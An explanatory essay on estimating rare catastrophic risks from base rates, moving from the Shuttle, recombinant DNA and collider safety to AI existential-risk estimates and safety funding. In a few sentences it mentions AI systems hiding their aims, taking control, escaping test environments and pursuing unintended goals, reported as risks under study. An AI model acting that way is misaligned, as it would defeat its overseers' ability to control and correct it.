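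Damage found after those flights was a better warning. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters. In a test, a seal had failed only when engineers cut it three times as deep as the worst erosion, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all, so any erosion meant that the design had failed. *Challenger* was lost when a seal in one of its boosters failed completely.

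Feynman used the same kind of reasoning to estimate the risk from the main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 times in the first half and three in the second. He guessed that there would be at least one new kind of failure in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission took about 500 seconds of engine time, so his guess implied a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The manufacturer's engineers said 1 in 10,000, and NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000.

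The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and two were lost, a rate of about 1 in 68. The chance of exactly two losses was 24% at the engineers' rate of 1 in 100, but less than one in a million at the managers' rate. The record therefore favours the engineers' rate by about 260,000 to one, although two losses are too few to distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 30 or 1 in 300.

*Columbia*, the second Shuttle lost, broke up in 2003 after insulating foam from its external fuel tank struck a wing during launch. Foam had hit Shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to accept it, much as they had accepted the eroded seals. Feynman had noted that nobody had examined the external tank or the winged orbiter as closely as the boosters and engines. The engineers' estimate of the overall failure rate was therefore a better guide than any list of known faults.

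### Gene technology without an accident record

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, work that became known as recombinant DNA research. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly called for a pause in some kinds of recombinant DNA research.

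About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California to decide how research in gene technology should proceed. They had no accidents to count and did not know whether a modified bacterium could survive in the gut or spread between people. They sorted experiments by how dangerous they might be and set precautions to match, without trying to calculate the probability of an epidemic.

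Participants agreed that most research could resume, some of it only in sealed laboratories and with weakened bacteria that would die outside them. They agreed to postpone the experiments they considered riskiest, such as copying the genes of highly dangerous microbes. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into detailed rules in 1976.

The institutes began to relax the rules in 1978, as evidence about the suspected dangers came in. Specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause epidemics. Researchers also put DNA from a mouse virus into the bacteria and exposed mice to them. The DNA was far less infectious in that form than as part of the virus.

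No known illness had come from the research either, but that was weaker evidence. If an accident has probability p in each experiment, the chance of no accident in n independent experiments is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

highest rate that still fits the record ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 10,000 experiments without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,300. These experiments also provided little evidence about the most dangerous kinds, which nobody had been allowed to do. The studies on mice were more useful because they directly tested the feared sequence of events.

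Critics have disagreed about whether Asilomar was too strict or too lenient. James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the call for a pause but later regretted it and considered the restrictions unnecessary. Other critics objected that the scientists had mostly regulated themselves and set aside questions about biological weapons and the ethics of changing human genes. Accidents may have been rare since then partly because of the precautions, so the safety record does not settle the dispute.

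### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Some physicists and members of the public worried that particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, could destroy the Earth. They feared that a collision might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself.

Physicists used evidence from nature to estimate the risk of a collider disaster. Cosmic rays have hit the Moon and other bodies with more energy than any collider can produce for billions of years without destroying them. Using such reasoning, one group put the risk of a dangerous strangelet from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State at less than 2 in a billion per year.

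Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take such a figure at face value. The physicists had calculated the probability of disaster on the assumption that their argument was sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the figure in the safety report, and P(X|not A) is the probability of disaster if the argument contains a serious flaw. Suppose the report gives a risk of one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. Then

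P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The next table keeps those two assumptions and changes only the report's figure.

| Risk in the report | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a million |
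| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | about 1 in a million |

The correction hardly affects a risk of 10%, but it makes extremely small figures almost meaningless. The last row is realistic. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰ at a conference on global catastrophic risks.

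Serious scientific arguments sometimes contain flaws. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The strangelet argument had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would make the chance of at least one error about 0.3%.

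In 2005, after the New York collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety case. People can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would observe a surviving planet even if most planets were destroyed. The Earth's survival is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year, so fixing the flaw did not reveal a large danger in this case.

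Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the Large Hadron Collider shortly before it opened. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They found no argument in the safety report that justified a number that low.

A defender of the collider could reply that nobody has shown the number to be higher either. A flawed proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous, and P(X|not A) could be one in a billion if there was never much reason to expect a disaster. Ord and colleagues accept that a harmless act such as dropping a pencil makes destruction no more likely. The formula does not determine whether the risk from a collider is closer to that of dropping a pencil or of setting off an untested bomb.

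Giving several arguments reduces the problem, and in 2008 Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three. First, any black holes from the collider would quickly evaporate. Second, stable black holes would have to lose their electric charge rapidly to be dangerous when made by a collider but harmless when made by cosmic rays, and current physics suggests that they could not. Third, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three arguments each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a billion. But a mistake in the underlying physics could affect more than one of them, just as one tsunami disabled 12 generators.

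### Where counting helped and where it fell short

A base rate includes the times when nothing happened, which memory and news reports usually leave out. The range safety officer counted the rockets that flew safely as well as the 121 that failed, and Rose and Sweeting counted thousands of uneventful reactor-years. Physicists used a count of cosmic-ray collisions, which nobody could have remembered. At Asilomar there was nothing to count, so the participants had to rely on what they could imagine going wrong until experiments gave them better evidence.

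Counting serious failures gives poor estimates when they are rare. Counting near misses gets more information from a short record. Suppose 20 near misses occur in 2,000 reactor-years and engineers judge that each had a 1 in 50 chance of melting the core. This gives an expected 0.4 core melts, or one per 5,000 reactor-years, even if no core has melted. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) used this approach in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* to supplement calculated rates for mainly Western reactors. The 1 in 50 is still a judgment, and people can easily treat a near miss as proof of safety, as NASA's managers did.

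Base rates can also go out of date. Rose and Sweeting found, using one list of nuclear accidents, that the yearly probability of an accident at a reactor fell from 1% in 1963 to 0.4% in 2010. A shorter list from the *Guardian* showed no clear improvement. Neither list is complete, because the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps its members' accident reports public for only 12 months. On the longer list, the United States had more than three times as many accidents per reactor-year as the rest of the world. Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American reactors failed more often or Americans were better at finding and recording failures.

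## What base rates can say about AI risk

NASA's officials rejected a base rate for rocket failures because it came from rockets that carried no people. Psychologists have found a milder form of this behaviour in many experiments, where people give base rates too little weight when they have more specific information. With AI, people also disagree about which base rate applies.

### Engineers and lawyers

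In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 that the descriptions were of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions, supposedly picked at random, and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. One man, Jack, took no interest in politics and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Participants could earn a bonus if their answers were close to those of an expert panel.

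By Bayes' rule, the odds that a man is an engineer should be 5.4 times as high in the second group as in the first for any given description. If a description leads to an answer of 50% in the first group, it should lead to 84% in the second. The average answers were 50% and 55%. For a man called Dick, whose description contained no clue to his job, the median was 50% in both groups. Yet when participants had no description, they correctly answered 30% and 70%.

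The five-point gap was too large to be chance, so participants had used the base rate to some extent. Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, reviewed this and later experiments and concluded that people almost always use base rates to some degree. People use base rates more when they have learned them from experience, when a problem is stated in frequencies, and when the base rate is reliable. Roy-Stang and Davies add that how much people rely on a base rate depends on how much they trust the data behind it.

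People often underweight new evidence too, according to *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*. One way to describe both errors is to raise each part of Bayes' rule to a power:

odds after the evidence = (odds before the evidence)ᵃ × (likelihood ratio)ᵇ

If a and b are both 1, this is Bayes' rule, and an AI researcher who starts at 5% and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 arrives at 14%. If only a is one half, the researcher gives the starting odds too little weight and arrives at 41%. If only b is one half, the researcher gives the evidence too little weight and arrives at 8%. The two errors therefore push the estimate in opposite directions when the starting estimate is low and the evidence points to higher risk.

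Kahneman and Tversky could tell which answers were wrong because they had told participants how many engineers there were. Koehler points out that real-world base rates are often ambiguous and unstable, so someone who gives them little weight is not necessarily making a mistake.

### A rule for events that have never happened

AI research began in the mid-1950s and has caused no existential catastrophe in about 70 years. The observed frequency of zero is a poor estimate of the risk, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

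The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way round this in the eighteenth century, now called the rule of succession. It rests on three assumptions:

- The event has the same unknown probability p in every trial.
- The trials are independent once p is fixed.
- Before any trial, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

After n trials without the event, the rule then gives

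chance of the event in the next trial = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

chance of at least one event in the next m trials = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

If each year of AI research is a trial, the chance of an existential catastrophe next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. The chance of at least one in the 74 years to 2100 is 74/145, or 51%.

The calculation can also treat each major technology as a trial. If a historian lists 200 of them, from the plough to the jet engine, and none has caused an existential catastrophe, the chance that the next one will is 1/202, or about 0.5%. This figure has no time limit, yet it is only about a hundredth of the earlier one. Both calculations are arithmetically correct and use a history in which the predicted event has never occurred.

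Other choices of reference class give other answers:

| Trials | Number without a catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Years since modern neural networks took off in 2012 | 14 | 83% by 2100 |
| Years of AI research | 70 | 51% by 2100 |
| Years of human existence | about 300,000 | 0.02% by 2100, from any cause |
| Nuclear weapons and engineered microbes | 2 | 25% for the next such technology |
| Major technologies | 200 | 0.5% for the next one |
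| Inventions of every kind | 10,000 | 0.01% for the next one |

The shortest records give the highest risk estimates because a short record can rule out very little. Rock and roll is also about 70 years old and has not ended humanity, so the rule gives it a 51% chance of doing so by 2100.

This absurd result comes from the third assumption, that every value of p is equally likely. The average is then 50%, so in 1956 the rule would have given AI research a 50% chance of ending humanity within a year and a 99% chance of doing so by 2026. The next table uses priors (starting beliefs about p) that give more weight to lower risks, except in the first row, which uses Laplace's.

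| Average yearly risk assumed at the start | Chance of catastrophe in 74 years, before seeing any record | The same, after 70 years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 51% |
| 1% | 43% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 6.9% | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.73% | 0.73% |

The 70 quiet years substantially change the estimate only for someone who began by expecting disaster. In the last row they have no visible effect, so the result is just the starting assumption carried forward to 2100.

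The first assumption also fails. A chess program from 1960 could not escape human control, so the years before about 2020 provide little evidence about today's systems. Treating each technology as a trial requires a similar assumption, that AI is about as likely to cause a catastrophe as earlier technologies such as the plough. Someone who thinks AI is the first technology that could pursue its own aims will reject that comparison. But every technology is new in some way, and as with reactor accidents, excluding every case that differs leaves no cases from which to estimate a rate.

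### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on estimates of the probability of extinction through AI. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a record of accurate forecasts, and none of these can justify the estimates for AI.

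Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts as comparable, which is good enough for setting prices. Comparable cases are harder to choose for political events. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, noted that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction through AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

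A good model can help researchers estimate the risk of an event that has never been observed. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to destroy civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how much dust would cause global crop failure. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments act, and no comparable model exists for either.

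Narayanan and Kapoor make a more mathematical argument about track records. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that reliably showing the other forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard score and about a trillion under the squared penalty.

Comparing total scores makes the error look harder to detect than it is, because everyday events outweigh the rare ones. Among every 2,000 events that the cautious forecaster gives a 1% chance, 20 should happen, but only about 10 would. Chance alone would produce a shortfall that large only about one time in a hundred. But telling much smaller probabilities apart, such as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, would take tens of thousands of comparable events, and forecasters have far fewer for AI.

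Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because the first of those two scores gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens. An unsure forecaster therefore has reason to choose a figure near the top of the plausible range. But someone who thinks 1% and 1 in a million are equally likely to be right should say about 0.5%, the average of the two, so a figure near the top of the range isn't necessarily inflated. They mention that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but leave out the reasons because they think people who want to restrict AI must justify their numbers. That argument is about who carries the burden of proof and doesn't show which error is larger.

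Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case concerns political legitimacy. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, governments would ask for evidence before changing any law. A government that bans the open release of AI models burdens particular companies and users, and owes them a reason they could accept. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development. They see a use for forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on employment, where forecasters can build a track record.

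### Deciding without a reliable number

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay cites the blogger Scott Alexander, a prominent defender of giving probabilities to unique events, who argues that nothing is wrong with the practice in principle. They largely agree with him, but they object to using unreliable numbers in policy.

A reply from decision theory is that governments cannot avoid using a probability, because their decisions imply one. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the classic argument in the 1950s. He showed that people whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency act as if they had assigned probabilities, whether or not they ever state them. Suppose a safety measure costs 10 billion dollars and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 100 trillion. On average it is worth the money if

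probability of the catastrophe > 10 billion ÷ (0.1 × 100 trillion) = 0.1%

A government that accepts the other figures and still rejects the measure is acting as if the probability were below 0.1%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) takes a similar approach. It calls calibrating an overall probability "a daunting task" and instead examines how high a risk a well-meaning planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth.

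The reply is correct but incomplete. A government could also reject the measure because it doubts that the measure would remove a tenth of the risk, or because it considers the measure an unjustified limit on people's freedom. In either case, the decision is weak evidence of what the government believes the probability to be.

A reader made a simpler objection in the essay's comments. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident of that either. The reader agreed that policies should be helpful if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also be helpful if it is high.

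Another commenter raised a problem that affects every estimate of AI risk. Astronomers can give the chance that an asteroid will hit if nobody tries to deflect it. AI risk has no such natural baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable simply to sell them. An expert who gives an estimate of 5% may therefore already be assuming a great deal of safety work, and readers can't tell how much. The 2025 study of 24 AI risks partly addressed this by asking for each estimate with and without new precautions.

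Rough estimates can also be good enough for ranking options. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) defends its uncertain figures partly on the ground that they could help security teams decide which defences to build first. It adds that experts who publish numbers can find out exactly where they disagree.

A rough estimate of AI risk is enough to choose between some projects but not others. Suppose two projects cost the same, and one would remove a tenth of the risk of AI catastrophe while the other would remove a fiftieth. The first is better whether the risk is 0.38% or 25%. But if the choice is between an AI project that removes a hundredth of the AI risk and an equally expensive health project that removes a tenth of a 0.5% risk from pandemics, the health project is better only if the AI risk is below 5%. Medians from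 different groups of experts fall on both sides of 5%, so rough estimates do not settle that choice.

### Counting incidents

Base rates are much more useful for AI-related harms that have already happened many times. People have used AI systems for fraud and hacking, and AI systems have failed in ways that hurt people or cost money. Anyone can count these events, although the records have large gaps.

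Public lists of AI incidents depend heavily on news reports, and companies have reasons to keep their failures quiet. A list can grow because outsiders are looking harder, as with the incidents of 2026, even if failures are no more common. Companies also seldom publish how often people use their systems without harm, which anyone calculating a rate would need to know.

Statisticians can estimate how many events are missing from two lists by comparing them. Suppose one list has 40 incidents, another has 30, and 12 appear on both. The second list includes 12 of the first list's 40, or 30%. If it includes 30% of all incidents, there were 100 in total, and the two lists together contain 58 of them. The method assumes that the lists are independent. If both rely on the same newspapers, they will overlap too much, and the estimated total will be too low.

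Even cybersecurity, where records go back much further, lacks good figures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists scarce data and rapid change among the field's major problems. The most widely used score in cybersecurity rates how severe a software weakness is but largely leaves out how likely anyone is to exploit it.

Extrapolating from small AI incidents to large ones, as is done with asteroids, gives results that depend heavily on how quickly incidents become rarer as their cost rises. Suppose incidents that cost more than a million dollars occur 100 times a year, and each tenfold increase in cost makes them ten times rarer. An incident costing more than 100 billion dollars would then occur once in 1,000 years. If each tenfold increase makes them only five times rarer, it would occur once in 31 years. A short and incomplete list of incidents could easily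 be consistent with both rates.

A deeper problem is that counting minor AI failures doesn't give a frequency for catastrophes. The same physics applies to small and large asteroids, but a chatbot giving bad medical advice may have little in common with AI systems hiding their aims and taking control. Escapes of AI agents from test environments are closer to such a catastrophe, but there have been few of them, and someone must still judge how often one would lead to a permanent loss of control.

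### Building an estimate from parts

Nuclear engineers lacked an accident record, so they combined the failure rates of parts to estimate risk. Several groups tried to do something similar for AI in 2025 and 2026. The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI calls for developers to estimate risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define those methods. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no agreement on what they are.

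Fault trees transfer badly to AI because they require engineers to list in advance the ways a system can fail. AI systems work on almost any task in almost any setting, and they can fail in ways that hide the error. Jackson and colleagues describe one adaptation that therefore gives broad bands of risk instead of exact probabilities and records every assumption behind them.

Murray and colleagues built the most detailed models so far, for nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies four quantities:

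expected damage per year = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack

They first estimated these quantities for a world where AI was hardly used, using data on past attacks, case studies and expert review. Then they estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had AI systems with given scores on two benchmarks of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. Someone who tests a new AI system can put its scores into the model and get a new estimate of the damage. In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems available in 2025 increased the expected damage, and systems that could do every task in the benchmarks increased it further.

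These models use measured benchmark scores but rely on judgment to estimate how a score affects the number of attackers. Nine cybersecurity experts made these judgments for one kind of attack, in two rounds with a discussion in between. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. These disagreements compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If one expert thinks AI increases each of the four quantities by 20% and another thinks it increases each by 60%, the first expects total damage to double and the second expects it to rise more than sixfold.

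Because experts' time is expensive, Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible figures. The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts but expected less extra damage and were more certain of their answers. That certainty is weak evidence of accuracy, since answers from similar language models are unlikely to be independent. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

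Each of their models is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it. Another proposal, which Jackson and colleagues compare with this approach, uses such networks to set risk thresholds for AI. Researchers can update a network when test results or incident reports arrive, and can include attack steps that depend on one another. However, a network can require many probabilities. An event with three possible causes, each present or absent, requires eight, one for each combination, and an event with ten such causes requires 1,024. When data are missing, experts have to supply these numbers, and Jackson and colleagues note that well-calibrated ones are hard to obtain. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the cyberattack study, also uses expert judgment where data are lacking.

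Base rates offer little help in estimating the probability of existential catastrophe, so experts have to rely almost entirely on judgment. *The Economics of p(doom)* splits this probability into four components and gives illustrative values that match well-known people's estimates. For Yann LeCun's estimate of under 0.01%, it sets the first component at 50% and the other three at 1% each. Because these values were chosen to match the estimates, they are not evidence for them.

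*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out a split that avoids any assumption of independence. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused through AI, and E a permanent, existential loss. Then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E|C) + P(E and not C)

The last term covers a gradual and permanent loss of human control without any single disaster. The paper calls the multiplication in the first term "an accounting identity, not a risk estimate". Suppose better models and incident records showed that P(C) was exactly 10%. The first term would be 0.1% if humanity had a 1% chance of never recovering from such a catastrophe, and 5% if that chance were 50%. Humanity has recovered from every disaster so far, but none involved an AI system that might still be working against the recovery.

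## How judgments of AI risk reach safety budgets

Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, but funders still have to decide how much to spend on AI safety instead of other causes, which kinds of safety work to support, and which applicants to fund. Each decision depends on a different judgment, so a bias that affects one may not affect the others.

### From a probability to a grant

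A funder could work out the value of a grant by multiplying four numbers:

value = probability of catastrophe × loss × share of the probability that the project removes × chance that nobody else would pay

Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of 5% and would cost $100 trillion, and a project would remove a millionth of that probability. If there is an even chance that someone else would pay for the project, the grant is worth $2.5 million. If the probability of catastrophe is only 0.5%, the grant is worth $250,000, and a project that costs $1 million is no longer worth funding.

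A change in the estimate of total AI risk doesn't change how AI-safety grants rank against each other, so a biased estimate mainly affects how much money goes to AI safety. Judgments about particular routes to catastrophe and particular applicants have more influence on which projects receive it.

| Decision | Main judgment | How bias could enter |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety or another cause | Probability of catastrophe | Question wording, answer format or a suggested number moves the estimate |
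| Which kind of safety work | Share of the risk that comes from each route | A recent failure or a detailed scenario gets too much weight |
| Which applicant | Chance that the project succeeds | A familiar name or a vivid proposal comes to mind more easily |

Even a large error in a funder's estimate of the total risk may not change its spending, because it can't give away more than its staff can assess or good projects can use. Suppose a funder wants to spend 500 million dollars a year, but its staff can assess only 200 million dollars' worth of grants. If it halved its estimate of the risk and therefore wanted to spend only 250 million, it would still spend 200 million.

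This limit has affected at least one large funder. Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its spending for a year or two. When the organisation looked for opportunities it was missing, it also found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

The expected date of advanced AI can also affect spending. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research, opens with the steady progress of AI systems and notes that many AI researchers and developers expect human-level AI within a decade. It then discusses the danger that such systems might pursue unintended goals. A funder who expects human-level AI in 5 years has more reason to hurry than one who expects it in 30, even if both assign the same probability to catastrophe.

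### Disaster relief and the Olympic Games

It is hard to measure how much a memorable AI failure affects spending, because nearly all funders hear about it at the same time. Disaster relief offers a better test, since some disasters appear on television and similar ones do not.

Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, give the example of two storms in India. The first killed 250 people when there was little other news, and American television covered it. Two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released relief money. The second storm, in May 1999, killed 278 people on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims received no American relief.

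Eisensee and Strömberg examined 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19% of them. Worse disasters attract both more news coverage and more aid, so simply comparing covered and uncovered disasters would be misleading. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked at competing news, which is unrelated to how much help the victims need. They measured it by whether the Olympic Games were on and by how many minutes the evening news gave to its top three items.

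| Competing news | Change in chance of coverage | Change in chance of relief |
|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | −5 points | −5 to −6 points |
| 2.4 extra minutes on the top three items | −4 points | −3 points |

The second row shows how the researchers calculated the effect of coverage. If the extra minutes caused 4 in 100 disasters to lose coverage and 3 in 100 to lose relief, then about three quarters of the disasters that lost coverage also lost relief. Using both measures, they estimated that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 70 percentage points.

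That estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 25 points, and estimating the effect from the Olympics alone produces an impossible 110 points. It also applies only to borderline disasters, which appear on the news only when little else is happening. The largest disasters get relief with or without coverage, and many small ones get none either way. Across all disasters, coverage raised the chance of relief by 16 points at most.

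The Olympics might have affected relief by distracting officials rather than by displacing news. To check this, Eisensee and Strömberg left out the four Games that caused political disputes, and the result did not change. They also found no link between competing news and the number of people the disasters killed or affected.

A disaster during the Olympics had to kill about three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of receiving relief. The kind of disaster mattered even more. The networks covered about 30% of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but fewer than 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. The researchers estimated that a food shortage had to kill about 39,000 times as many people as an eruption to be as likely to get coverage. They got that ratio by extending a fitted formula far beyond most of the data, so its direction is more reliable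 than its size. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar preference for sudden events in 135 million news articles published since 2016. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires received much more attention than floods and droughts.

The relief study does not show why coverage mattered. Officials may have come to think the disaster was more important, they may have expected credit for helping, or they may have expected voters to complain if they did nothing. In the last two cases, spending follows the news even though nobody has misjudged the disaster.

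Government institutes for AI safety face similar pressure from voters, but private foundations don't. Foundations may also be less sensitive to one evening's news because they can spend months on a grant of several million dollars, whereas until 2002 officials made an ambassador's declaration within days and it initially released at most $25,000.

### Research money after epidemics

Epidemics are a closer comparison for AI safety research, because the money pays for knowledge that takes years to produce. In *Ebola research funding*, Fitchett, Lichtman and colleagues (2016) added up research grants for Ebola and the related Marburg virus from 1997 to April 2015. Funders awarded 42% of the $1.035 billion total in 2014 and early 2015, during an outbreak in West Africa that killed more than 11,000 people. Funding averaged about $35 million a year before 2014 and $330 million a year from then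 until April 2015.

Part of this ninefold increase was a reasonable response to new evidence. The outbreak showed that Ebola could spread much further than it had before, and it gave researchers a chance to test vaccines on people at risk. The figures don't show how much of the increase, if any, was an overreaction to a frightening event.

Funders appear to have given too little to coronavirus research before COVID-19. According to *The allocation of US$105 billion in global funding from G20 countries*, coronaviruses received about half a billion dollars between 2000 and 2017, or 0.5% of the infectious disease research funding it tracked. By 4 August 2020, the same research group had tracked 1.6 billion dollars for work on COVID-19.

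Coronaviruses had caused a deadly epidemic before, when SARS appeared in 2002, but interest in it did not last. *How scientific research reacts to international public health emergencies* counts 716 publications on SARS in 2004, and the number declined continuously afterwards. Publications on H1N1 influenza, Ebola and Zika also peaked within two years of an outbreak.

The decline was not obviously a mistake, since there have been no known SARS infections since 2004. But researchers already knew that respiratory viruses were among the most likely causes of a pandemic, and that remained true after SARS disappeared. Funding for AI safety could similarly fall after a year without a prominent failure, even if the danger of a different failure had grown.

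### Who pays for AI safety

A few wealthy donors and a small number of professional grantmakers provide much of the money for independent AI-safety work. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that there are 30 to 60 such grantmakers worldwide. In March 2026 they directed hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Hazell expected the total to pass a billion soon.

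Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is one of the largest funders of AI safety. Much of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It invites applications in areas it chooses in advance, and its grantmakers also look for people who could found new organisations. One of its grants, worth $36 million, supports Redwood Research, which helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face.

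The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Several outside recommenders estimate how much good each additional amount of money would do at each applicant, and software turns their estimates into suggested grants. The smaller AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund says in *Our grantmaking process* that it accepts a high risk of failure when a project's success could be very valuable, and compares itself to a venture capital firm.

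AI companies and people close to them also fund safety work. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that its foundation would give $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", but did not say how much each would receive. Counting the full $25 billion as AI safety money would greatly overstate the funding for safety.

Government institutes depend on legislators for funding. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill published in June 2026, would give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The center would receive that money only if Congress passed the bill and approved the spending.

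Fortune (2025) reports that one critic, the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, traced more than a billion dollars for work on existential risk from AI to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Open Philanthropy disputed the account. Weiss-Blatt's later map gives a total of 2.879 billion dollars, but this includes money that donors are expected to spend as well as money already spent.

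Her totals also cover many years, whereas Hazell gives a yearly figure, so the two can't be compared directly. A large total doesn't show that donors manufactured public distrust. People might distrust AI because of their own experience, and donors might support campaigns because they share those worries.

Some safety funding has gone to changing opinion about AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. More recently, campaigners have turned to social media. The videos on the campaign group ControlAI's YouTube channel together received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration in 2025 received 1.6 million. Safety budgets can therefore affect how people judge the risk, which may in turn affect later budgets.

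### A recommender short of time

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, he writes that he worked well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025 but still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, so "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable."

One of his shortcuts was to give low priority to whole categories of projects, including those that train new researchers, because he expected other funders to support them. This saves time and works well if other funders do support them, but if every recommender makes the same assumption, nobody funds those projects.

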